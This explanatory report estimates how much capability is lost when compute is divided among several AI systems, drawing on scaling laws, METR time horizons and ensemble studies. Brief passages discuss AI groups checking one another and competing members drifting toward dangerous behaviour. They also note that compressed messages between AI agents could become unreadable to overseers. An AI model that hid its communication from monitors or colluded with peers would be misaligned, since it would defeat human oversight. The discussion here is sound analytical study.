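# Splitting compute among several AI systems: the cost in capability and the gain in safety

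## What it means to split compute among AI systems

Artificial intelligence systems run on many specialised computer chips, and they generally become more capable with more computation, or compute. Splitting compute means dividing a fixed amount of it among several systems instead of giving it all to one. Each system is then generally less capable than a single system with all the compute would be. Splitting may also provide some safety, because no single system is as powerful as it could have been and because people could set the systems to check one another.

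Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated for the research group Epoch AI that Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs a month as large as the one that produced GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023. That comes to about 70 runs over the 90 to 100 days that the original took. An operator with three months of the site could therefore train one model with about 70 times the compute used to train GPT-4, or four models with about 17 times each. The chips that train such models also run them, so after training the operator could give one model the whole site or four models a quarter each. Epoch AI points out that a data centre can carry many workloads at once and need not serve a single training run.

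### Compute, models and agents

Compute here means the amount of calculation a given stock of hardware can do, counted in arithmetic operations. Some writers use the word for the chips themselves. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for the model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations.

A model is a network of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. During training, the developer feeds the network a huge number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The first and broadest stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. The computation used in both stages is called training compute.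 A developer uses it once per model, and the result is a file of weights that anyone who has it can copy.

Running compute, also called inference compute, is the compute a trained model uses each time it works on a task. It affects both the model's performance and its operating cost. Reasoning systems write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and each step takes compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of capability gains since January 2025 to post-training and to this extra compute at the time of use. Dividing running compute among several systems may therefore reduce their capability even if each one has been fully trained.

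An agent is a model set to work on a task over many steps, with tools and a memory of what it has done. Systems can be hard to count. A product such as ChatGPT is a single system to its users but combines several models of different sizes. In this report, a concentrated system is one AI system that receives the whole hardware budget, however many parts it has.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, its data and its training compute, so it can be used to estimate the effect of a split before anyone trains the models. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version in which the error is A × C^(−α), where C is the training compute and A and α are constants fitted to past runs, with α between 0 and 1. Error falls as compute rises, but each added operation reduces it by less. The formula covers only the reducible loss,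 the part of the error that a better model could remove. Comparing the formula's values at C and C/4 gives an estimate of how much a four-way split would raise each model's reducible loss.

### Separate training, copying and rival ownership

People use the same words for at least three arrangements, and much confusion follows, because each one divides different things.

| Split | What it divides | What it leaves whole |
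|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models under one owner | Training compute, and usually running compute | Control, research knowledge, the stock of hardware |
| Copies of one trained model | Running compute | Training compute and the weights, faults included |
| Models held by rival owners | Training compute, running compute, research knowledge, control | Whatever the rivals have in common anyway, such as published research and chip suppliers |

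Training four models from scratch gives each its own weights but only a quarter of the training budget. Running four copies of one finished model takes no additional training compute, and each copy benefits from the full budget. However, the copies have identical weights, so an input that misleads one is likely to mislead the rest. When several systems fail at once from a common cause like this, it is called a shared failure.

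Some cases fall in between. Developers often train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a method called distillation. Four students of one teacher have four sets of weights but may have learned the same mistakes from it.

Compute is already split among rival developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates how much compute five of them use for research, training and running models: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Knowledge is split too, since each company can keep its data and methods secret, and each may then have to discover what another already knows. A developer doesn't have to own the machines it uses. Epoch AI's record of the largest data centres lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. Several separate systems can therefore use one stock of machines, either by taking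 turns or by each using a share. This is called pooled hardware.

These arrangements also stack. Each of the five companies can run many copies of several models.

A fair test of how much any way of splitting compute reduces capability must give the single system and the group the same total compute. The two writers who supplied much of the vocabulary for groups of AI systems made a different comparison.

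### Bostrom's forms of superintelligence

In *Forms of Superintelligence*, a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described three ways an intellect could far exceed the human one. Speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A simulated brain running at a million times biological speed would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. Firms and scientific communities are groups of the same kind, but they fall well short of that threshold. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees.

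Splitting compute pushes hardware towards what Bostrom called collective superintelligence. He expected this form to do best on problems that break into parts the members can pursue in parallel and verify independently. He expected speed superintelligence to do better where many steps must be done in order. He also suspected that no loosely organised collective could solve problems with many interdependent parts and no way to check a partial solution. For example, he doubted that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which was the work of one genius.

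*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, goes further and suggests that a comparably fast single intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well. Dividing the work adds communication and doesn't make any member of the group faster. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one would. The guide considers a possible exception, which is that a collective may have more varied knowledge and approaches. This exception is doubtful because a single fast system could also try different approaches at different times.

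Bostrom, however, claims that each form of superintelligence could, given time, develop the technology to create the others, which seems reassuring for anyone who favours a split. Their "indirect reaches" are therefore equal, but their "direct reaches", meaning what each can do by itself, may have no definite ordering.

Bostrom's claim is much weaker than it looks because it sets no limit on time or resources. Two systems that can both eventually reach the same result may do so decades apart. Bostrom put present-day human intelligence in the same class, assuming that people will one day build some kind of superintelligence. An operator cannot use a class that includes both today's humans and a mind a million times faster to judge whether four quarter-sized models will do next year's work as well as one large one. Bostrom was also comparing systems that are already superintelligent, and a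 quarter of the budget may not produce one.

His illustration of a loose collective also differs from a split. MegaEarth is a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one Newton or Einstein arises per ten billion people, then 700,000 of them are alive there at once. The example adds minds without making each one smaller, whereas splitting compute requires each system to be smaller.

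People disagree about how much additional minds contribute, even when adding them takes no compute from the others. A commenter on the reading-group guide reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blamed this on scientific organisation failing to scale. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easier discoveries. Nobody in the exchange had data that could distinguish between the explanations.

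Copies of a program would avoid some of the troubles of human groups. Bostrom's "copy clan", a set of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would have no conflicts of purpose to settle. Its members could also exchange memories as files, so that each would know what any of them had learned in the past hour. This exchange needs a common format, however, and would not work between just any two machine intelligences. Separately trained models would mostly have to talk to one another instead. That adds to coordination cost, which is the compute, time and information lost when agents pass work to one another.

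### Ngo's collective AGI

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Ngo expected people to end up dealing with groups of AGIs, because developers may well train them together, and a developer who trains only one will have strong reasons to copy it many times.

The members of a collective AGI in this sense cooperate because it suits each of them, whereas the modules of a single AGI are trained together towards one objective. A collective also differs from a network of specialised AI services because its members are fairly alike, and each can take on many roles and might have large ambitions of its own.

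Ngo then compared a collective with a single AGI that could do as much intellectual work. This is a reasonable way to isolate the question of safety, but it leaves out any capability lost by splitting compute, because the two may need very different amounts of compute to reach the same ability.

Ngo saw some hope that a group of AI systems would be interpretable, meaning that people could understand what goes on inside it. Its members must pass information in a standardised language that people might be able to read, and restricting the bandwidth between them might help further. A commenter objected that well-compressed messages look like noise to anyone who can't decompress them, so restricting bandwidth could make the group harder to understand.

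The group is also more flexible because it can redesign its own norms and division of labour, while the modules of a single AGI fit together rigidly. Rigid parts probably work together better, though. Ngo asserted by analogy, without supporting measurements, that doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than having a second ordinary person join in the work. This is his assertion that bears most directly on the capability lost in a split.

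Fine-tuning, which is further training to change a model's behaviour, looks harder for a group. When the group works on one task, it is difficult to tell which member deserves credit for the result. A member that starts learning a new skill may also disrupt the others, and it may then learn to stop trying because the reward drops.

Splitting compute among several AI systems could lower or raise the group's agency, the degree to which it pursues goals of its own. Members with different goals may work against each other, making the group less single-minded. But competition among them may also drive the group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

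Ngo concluded that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the individual members, and that for a given training method it is unclear which form to prefer. He noted that developers may have to choose during training between making each AI more intelligent and running more copies so that the AIs learn to cooperate on a larger scale. If the amount of hardware is fixed, using more of it for one purpose leaves less for the other.

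One reader doubted that there is a real division between one AI and several, and proposed ways to sharpen it. One test is whether two sets of computers would both keep pursuing goals if every cable between them were cut. Another is whether their goals differ enough that each has reason to outguess the other. Copies of one model with one goal count as several systems on the first test and as one on the second. The reader also listed degrees of similarity, from bit-for-bit identical programs, through models that share an ancestor in training or differ only in their random starting point, to models of different design. That list is probably more useful for judging shared failures than the number of systems.

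### Prediction error, task success and capability lag

How large a loss in capability looks depends on the measure. The measure closest to how a model works is prediction error, which is how badly the model predicts text that its developer kept out of training. Scaling laws forecast this error directly, but Fogelson and colleagues observe that nobody has an obvious way to translate a difference in error into a difference in usefulness.

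Task success is easier to interpret. It is either the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes or the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The same two models can look similar on the first measure and very different on the second. Suppose a task consists of n independent steps and a model fails at each with probability ε, so its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A model completes a ten-step task 90 percent of the time if ε is 1 percent and 82 percent of the time if ε is 2 percent. But the longest task that each completes half the time is about 69 steps for the better model and 34 for the worse. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who would disagree about such a pair. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right at each check, and the other wants to hand over the longest job possible. Success on short tasks cannot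 exceed 100 percent, so extra compute will matter less and less to the first engineer as all models improve, but it may matter to the second indefinitely.

Capability lag expresses the difference in ability as the time by which a system with less compute trails one with more. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a study of agreements between countries to pause AI development, measures a follower's position in months of full-speed progress behind the leader and uses a lag of six months in its main example. The measure suits decisions about safety, where people often want to know how much time they have. However, the lag also depends on how fast the leaders progress. If their pace doubles, the same difference in ability amounts to half as many months.

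## How much a model loses when its training compute is divided

The operator of the Atlanta data centre could train one model with 70 times GPT-4's compute, or four with about 17 times each. A scaling law gives an estimate of how much worse each of the four would be. The usual form splits a model's prediction error by cause:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the average prediction error per token (a word or piece of a word). E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because language is partly unpredictable. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The constants a and b set how much error comes from having too few weights and too little text. The exponents α and β set how fast each kind of error falls as N and D grow. Researchers find all five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results. The last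 two terms together are the reducible loss.

### The cost of a split in prediction error

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so the compute C needed to train a model with N weights on D tokens is roughly 6 × N × D. With C fixed, a developer who wants a larger model must train it on less text.

Suppose that α and β are equal. If the developer then makes the model 1 percent larger and cuts the text by 1 percent, the first error term falls by about α percent and the second rises by about α percent. The exchange stops paying when the two terms are the same size, so that is the best balance. The product of the two terms is ab/(ND)^α, which depends only on compute. Since the terms are equal, each must be the square root of that product, and the reducible loss is twice that:

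reducible loss = 2 × √(ab) × (6/C)^(α/2)

The reducible loss therefore varies as C^(−α/2), so dividing compute by S multiplies this loss by S^(α/2). The α in Fogelson and colleagues' simpler formula applies directly to compute, so it corresponds to α/2 here. At the best balance, N and D both grow with the square root of compute, so each model in a four-way split would have half as many weights as the single model and train on half as much text.

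The best-known value of α is 0.34 for model size, from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, as cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). More recent fits give lower values. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Khang Ngo, 2026) measured the loss of 77 publicly available models on the same passages of recent text and found exponents from 0.191 for the Pythia family to 0.313 for the Delphi family.

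| Exponent α | Two models | Four models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.191 (Pythia) | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| 0.313 (Delphi) | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.43 |
| 0.34 (Chinchilla) | 1.13 | 1.27 | 1.48 |

The table gives the factor by which each model's reducible loss rises, without combining the smaller models' predictions. The increase looks modest for any of these exponents, and even smaller as a share of total error, because E doesn't change. If the reducible part were a tenth of a model's error, a four-way split at α = 0.34 would raise the total by less than 3 percent.

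Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted loss to model size alone, so halving their exponents assumes that the error from limited text falls at the same rate as the error from limited model size. If the two rates, β and α, differ, the exponent on compute is αβ/(α + β). With α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, for example, the factor for four models falls from 1.27 to 1.24, so assuming equal rates matters less than the choice of α. The recent exponents also depend on the estimate of E, which nobody can observe directly.

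A bigger complication is that text may run out before compute does. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that compute for pre-training, the first and broadest stage of training, grows fourfold a year while the stock of web text grows by only 3 percent. Splitting compute doesn't reduce the text available to each model, since four models can all train on the same web pages. Kim and colleagues studied a shortage of text at small scale, with 200 million tokens and no limit on compute. Under the standard training recipe, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million because it memorised its small training set. An owner who followed that recipe would have lost no capability by training two smaller models instead.

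Much stronger regularisation, which penalises large weights, restored the benefit of size. The loss then followed 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of weights in billions. A cut from 1.2 billion weights to 300 million would multiply the part of the loss that size can remove by about four, but the total loss would rise only from 3.47 to 3.60, or about 4 percent. If frontier developers really are short of text, the steep exponent matters less than it seems, because larger models have little error left that more weights could remove. Numbers from 200 million tokens can't safely be extrapolated to a frontier model, but the direction of the effect seems right.

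Splitting compute loses more capability when training methods work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help a great deal in large training runs but help little, or even do harm, in small ones. His example is mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network works on each token. With figures he invented for illustration, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. If this multiplier grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, a tenfold cut lowers it by about a quarter and so has the effect of a thirteenfold cut. A scaling law fitted to older models would miss this effect, though one fitted only to models that use the newer method would already include it.

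### The lag in months

Capability lag expresses the same loss in units of time. If the leaders' training compute grows g-fold each year, it takes ln S / ln g years to grow by a factor of S, so a model trained with 1/S of the leaders' current compute has as much as they used that long ago. At fourfold annual growth, halving the compute sets a model back 6 months, a four-way split sets it back 12, and a tenfold cut sets it back about 20.

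Fourfold annual growth in training compute fits the long-term data reasonably well. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database of notable models, estimates growth of about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, halving a model's training compute sets it back slightly under 6 months. However, about half the models in the database have no compute figure, and many of those are among the newest and strongest.

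Growth in training compute may have slowed. The highest estimate in the database is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is less than twice the figure for Grok 4, released in July 2025. If the compute used in leading runs grew only at that pace, about 1.7-fold a year, halving a model's compute would put it 15 months behind. Two estimates are too few to establish a trend, though, and an undisclosed run could easily be larger.

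Growth in the supply of chips suggests something in between. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the amount added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues, growth in the total will slow towards the same rate. Training runs can grow faster than this total only while developers devote an increasing share of it to single runs. At 2.5-fold growth a year, halving a model's training compute sets it back 9 months, and a tenfold cut sets it back 30 months.

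These figures count hardware and leave out better algorithms, which work in the smaller model's favour. A quarter-sized model trained today has the same compute as a leader's model of a year ago, but it benefits from everything researchers have learned since. If algorithms become h times as efficient each year, the lag is

ln S / (ln g + ln h)

Reliable values of h are scarce. Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies and uses threefold gains in an illustration. With g at 4 and h at 3, halving the compute sets the model back 3.3 months instead of 6. With h at 10, the setback is 2.3 months. The smaller model may not get the full benefit of new methods, since some work best at large scale.

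Progress may also have sped up. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A lag of 6 months at the old pace would be 3 months at the new one, or between 2 and about 4.6 months across that range.

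Outsiders cannot check this well. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up may also be limited to certain kinds of work. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. A split might therefore leave a model three months behind at writing code and six months behind at work that a computer cannot score.

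### From months to tasks

A few months can make a large difference to a model's abilities. METR tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50 percent chance of success. It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

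*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, a lag of m months divides the horizon by 2^(m/3.6). A six-month lag would divide it by 3.2, reducing 27 hours to about 8.5.

| Yearly growth assumed | Two models | Four models | Ten models |
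|---|---|---|---|
| Compute fourfold, no credit for algorithms | 6 months, 3.2 times shorter | 12 months, 10 times shorter | 20 months, 46 times shorter |
| Compute fourfold, algorithms threefold | 3.3 months, 1.9 times shorter | 6.7 months, 3.6 times shorter | 11 months, 8.5 times shorter |
| Compute fourfold, algorithms tenfold | 2.3 months, 1.5 times shorter | 4.5 months, 2.4 times shorter | 7.5 months, 4.2 times shorter |

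The rows differ so much because the top row attributes all the growth in time horizons to compute, although better algorithms also contributed. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) defend this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, using a model in which spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. In one projection based on OpenAI's own compute plans, models reached one-month tasks at 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

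Their result applies to an industry whose research slows down along with its hardware. But an owner who divides a final training budget among four models keeps the same researchers and total hardware, and can give all four models the same algorithms. The lower two rows therefore fit a split under one owner better. In that case, "three times shorter" is probably too large a reduction for halving the budget and about right for quartering it.

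With α at 0.34, halving the compute raises reducible loss by only 13 percent, but even in the middle row it cuts the time horizon by almost half. In the earlier model of a task as a chain of independent steps, the time horizon is inversely proportional to the chance of failing at each step, so that chance would have to rise by about 90 percent to produce such a fall. Failures on tasks must therefore be far more sensitive to compute than average prediction error is. Part of the reason may be that a split also divides the compute for post-training, which the scaling law leaves out.

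The conversion also treats a small model trained today as equivalent to a large one from some months ago, but the two may have different strengths even if their average ability is similar. And it assumes that METR's trend is right, which is uncertain for several reasons.

The estimated doubling time depends on the tasks used to measure it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) revised the set of tasks, which shortened the estimate for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131. On the revised set, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. A 6-month lag would make the tasks a model can complete 2.6 times shorter if the doubling time is 131 days, and about 4 times shorter if it is 89 days.

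Errors in the human times affect the time horizons more than they affect the estimated loss from splitting compute. That loss depends on the ratio between two models' time horizons, so an error that inflates both by the same factor cancels out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with those errors taken into account and found that the time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never moved by more than 10 percent. METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

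However, equal ratios of human time may not mean equal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a split shortens the time horizon from 27 hours to 14, the drop probably reflects a real loss, because both values are outside the flat range.

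The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble ordinary work. METR's standard set is mainly software, machine-learning and security tasks with clear rules for success. Kinniment and colleagues' update added tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

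*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real research work inside AI companies. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If time horizons in real work take twice as long to double as METR's, a four-way split in the middle row shortens the time horizon by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.6. Naam's data cover only a few months and cannot establish the true rate, but they suggest that METR's trend may overstate how much capability a split loses in everyday use.

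However, METR deliberately leaves out work that is trivial to divide. It would count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The time horizon therefore covers the kind of work in which several weaker models are least likely to make up for being weaker by dividing the work among themselves.

### Abilities that appear only at a certain scale

The loss described so far is a smooth function of compute. One objection is that some abilities are nearly absent in smaller models and appear quite suddenly above a certain size. Jason Wei and colleagues collected many apparent examples in 2022 and called them emergent abilities. If they were right, four models just below such a threshold might all lack an ability that the single large model has, and no formula fitted to average error would predict the gap.

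Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, at Stanford, replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and earns a point only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time scores about 1 percent. At 90 percent it scores about 12 percent, and at 97 percent about 54 percent. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. With partial credit, the same models would show gradual progress.

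Fithian's curve is a more recent example. A steadily improving model would cross the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes very quickly, so its time horizon would grow about fifteenfold with little change in ability. Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no true scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement. Every score can stretch some differences and squeeze others. If he is right, whether an ability "really" jumps depends on the measure chosen, and the original dispute has no general answer.

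The reply is more useful for predicting a loss of ability than for reassuring the owner of the hardware. It implies that an owner could train a few small models, score them with partial credit, and predict the loss. But many users need the whole answer to be correct, because a program with one wrong line may not run and a proof with one false step is invalid. An all-or-nothing score is the right one for these users, and the jump is real for them even if the underlying skill changes smoothly.

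METR's results suggest that this happens with individual tasks. Its GPT-5 agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which means it succeeded about half the time, on average, on tasks that take a person about that long. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied from one attempt to the next on the rest. The average success rate changes smoothly with task length because it mixes tasks the agent can do with tasks it cannot. A model with a quarter of the compute may therefore keep some abilities whole and lose others entirely, and its time horizon would not show which.

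## Whether combining separately trained models recovers the loss

An owner who has divided a training budget among four models can run all four on the same text and average their predictions. This combination is called an ensemble, and it usually predicts better than its typical member. Whether it also predicts better than one model trained with the whole budget depends mostly on how much training text is available.

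### Why an ensemble beats its average member

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose only two tokens are possible. One model gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, and another gives them 20 and 80 percent. Whichever token comes next, one model has a loss of 0.22 and the other a loss of 1.61, so their mean loss is 0.92. The averaged prediction gives each token 50 percent and has a loss of 0.69, which is 0.22 lower than the mean. If both models had given each token 50 percent, averaging would not have changed the loss.

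Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this improvement the spread. Their main method averages the logarithms of the members' probabilities and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Before the rescaling, the ensemble's loss on any token is exactly the mean of the members' losses. But the unscaled values add up to a total, Z, that is below 1 unless all the members agree. Dividing by Z raises every probability and lowers the loss by −ln Z. In the example, Z is 0.8 and −ln 0.8 is 0.22. Therefore

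mean loss of the members − loss of the ensemble = spread

and the spread depends only on how much the members disagree. If they all make the same mistake, averaging does nothing to correct it. Additional members also help less and less. A group of S similar models gains roughly 1 − 1/S of what an unlimited number would, so two models get half of the possible gain and four get three quarters.

The formula compares the ensemble with its average member, but the best member may do just as well as the ensemble. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), five separately trained models with 8 to 12 billion weights each wrote programs for machine-learning competitions, improving one another's work instead of averaging predictions. Their final program was 25.4 percent better than the average small model's but only 5.8 percent better than the best one's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The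 main benefit was that nobody had to know in advance which model was best. That matters less to an owner who trains four models in the same way, since they should be about equally good.

### An ensemble against one larger model

Before large language models were common, researchers disagreed about whether an ensemble of networks was better than one larger network. Ekaterina Lobacheva and colleagues reported in 2020 that several medium-sized image classifiers could beat one large classifier with the same total number of weights. Taiga Abe and colleagues argued in 2022 that ensembles were unnecessary because a larger single network could match them.

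Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied this question in language models. They used the Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi families, which include copies of the same model trained from different random starting points that can be combined as ensembles. They also used pairs of Qwen models from two generations and a family of their own small models that process text one character at a time. They made 72 comparisons among the public models, using web text collected in August 2026 so that the models were less likely to have seen it in training.

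In every family with a fitted trend, the spread shrank as the models grew, but the error that averaging could not remove shrank faster. The spread fell as N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights in each member and γ was between 0.118 and 0.200 for the public families. The remaining error fell with exponents between 0.24 and 0.33. Averaging therefore removes a growing share of the reducible loss. In the Delphi family, averaging an unlimited number of members would remove about 9 percent of that loss at 447 million weights and 14 percent at 9.7 billion. Part of the reason may be that as models grow, their predictions soon converge on easy tokens but still differ on hard ones.

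Even so, most of the ensembles they measured still had a higher loss than the larger single model.

If the trends continue, the ensemble will eventually win. Suppose an owner can train S models with N weights each or spend the same compute on one model. The single model does best with √S times as many weights and √S times as much text. The ensemble wins if its spread exceeds the single model's advantage over an average member. Using the scaling law for single models, with equal exponents for model size and text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues showed that this happens when N is larger than

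N* = [2a(1 − S^(−α/2)) / (c(1 − 1/S))]^(1/(α − γ))

Here 2a × N^(−α) is the reducible loss of one member, and c × N^(−γ) is the spread of an unlimited number of members. If N is in billions, 2a and c are the values of these two terms for a model with one billion weights.

For the DataDecide models trained on C4, a collection of cleaned web text, the fitted values are about 0.20 for 2a, 0.253 for α, 0.0216 for c and 0.162 for γ. At one billion weights, doubling the compute of a single model lowers its loss per byte of text by 8.4 percent of 0.20, or 0.0168. Averaging two one-billion-weight models lowers the loss by half of 0.0216, or 0.0108. The single model is therefore better, and averaging recovers about 64 percent of the loss caused by the split. This share grows as N^0.091, so it reaches 100 percent when each member has about 126 billion weights.

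The table extends the calculation to larger splits. All columns except the last are for members with one billion weights. The lag is based on the assumption that the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year, and it does not account for better algorithms.

| Split | Share of the added loss recovered | Share of the budget with which one model would predict as well | Lag of one member | Lag of the ensemble | Weights per member at which the ensemble wins |
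|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two models | 64% | 78% | 6 months | 2 months | 126 billion |
| Four models | 50% | 49% | 12 months | 6 months | 1.9 trillion |
| Ten models | 39% | 22% | 20 months | 13 months | 36 trillion |

Four small models that pool their predictions thus lose about as much capability as each half of a two-way split does by itself. This recovers a substantial part of the loss, but only in prediction error. The ensemble also needs about twice as much compute to run as the single model, because it runs all four members for every token, while the single model has only twice as many weights as one member.

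The figures in the last column are much less reliable than the others. The two exponents are so close that the formula raises its main ratio to the eleventh power, so small errors in the fit produce large errors in the threshold. Moving γ by one standard error in either direction, with everything else fixed, puts the threshold for two models between about 60 billion and 350 billion weights. Allowing for uncertainty about the irreducible loss, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put it between 20 billion and 750 billion for this family. For Pythia they got at least 2.9 trillion, even though they gave the larger model no additional text, a choice that should favour the ensemble. The largest DataDecide model has only 1.3 billion weights, so all of these thresholds are far outside the range of the data.

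The ensemble members disagreed more on chess games, folk tunes in musical notation, chemical formulas and computer-checkable proofs than on web text, sometimes several times as much. Many ensembles beat the larger single model on these kinds of text. An owner who mostly wants help in unusual fields might therefore lose less by splitting compute than the web-text figures suggest.

A cleverer rule for combining models might also recover more than averaging does. *The Law of Multi-Model Collaboration* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated groups drawn from 71 public models, assuming an ideal rule that picks, for each text, whichever model turns out to have the lowest loss on it. Under this rule, the paper estimated that loss approaches 1.25 as a group's total number of weights grows, against 2.21 for single models. The paper states that no working system corresponds to this rule.

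Choosing the winner afterwards makes any large group look better, because the lowest of many varying scores tends to fall as the group grows, even if no model is better than the others overall. The 71 models also came from various developers and didn't share a fixed training budget. The result is therefore a limit on what combining could achieve and can't show how much of the capability lost in a split an owner would recover. Still, pairs from different model families did better than pairs from the same family with as many weights in total. This suggests that four models of different design might recover more than four models made from one recipe, if the owner can make them equally good.

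### When training text is scarce

The single model's advantage depends partly on having more text to train on. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared one pair of DataDecide models, with 371 million weights each, against two larger models that each took about as much compute to train as the pair. A model with 759 million weights, trained on the same amount of text as each member of the pair, did worse than the pair by 0.0056. A model with 598 million weights, trained on about a quarter more text, tied with the pair. These models were at different stages of their training schedules, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how the result can change when a large model has no more new text to train on.

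The shortage was much more severe in the experiments of Kim and colleagues, which used 200 million tokens. There, the loss of a single model approaches an estimated 3.43 as the model grows. The loss of an ensemble of 300-million-weight models approaches 3.34 as members are added, and three members were enough to get below 3.43. Tuning the members better lowered the estimated limit to 3.27, and letting them grow in size as well as number lowered it to 3.17.

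The best settings for an ensemble were poor for a single model. Kim and colleagues got their lowest estimates by repeating the text twice as often and halving the regularisation, which made each member overfit. A member trained this way had a loss of 3.71, compared with 3.57 for the best single model of that size. The members also had to be large enough, because ensembles of 150-million-weight models approached a limit worse than 3.43.

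The improvement carried over to tests of knowledge and reasoning. On three sets of science and common-sense questions, an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each averaged 64.4 percent, while the best single model of that size scored 60.7 percent. Kim and colleagues also further trained copies of an existing model with 3 billion weights on mathematical text. One copy averaged 35.8 percent on mathematics tests, an ensemble of two averaged 38.8 percent, and an ensemble of eight averaged 40.6 percent. None of these studies tested ensembles on the long tasks that METR uses, so it is unknown how much of the lost time horizon an ensemble would recover.

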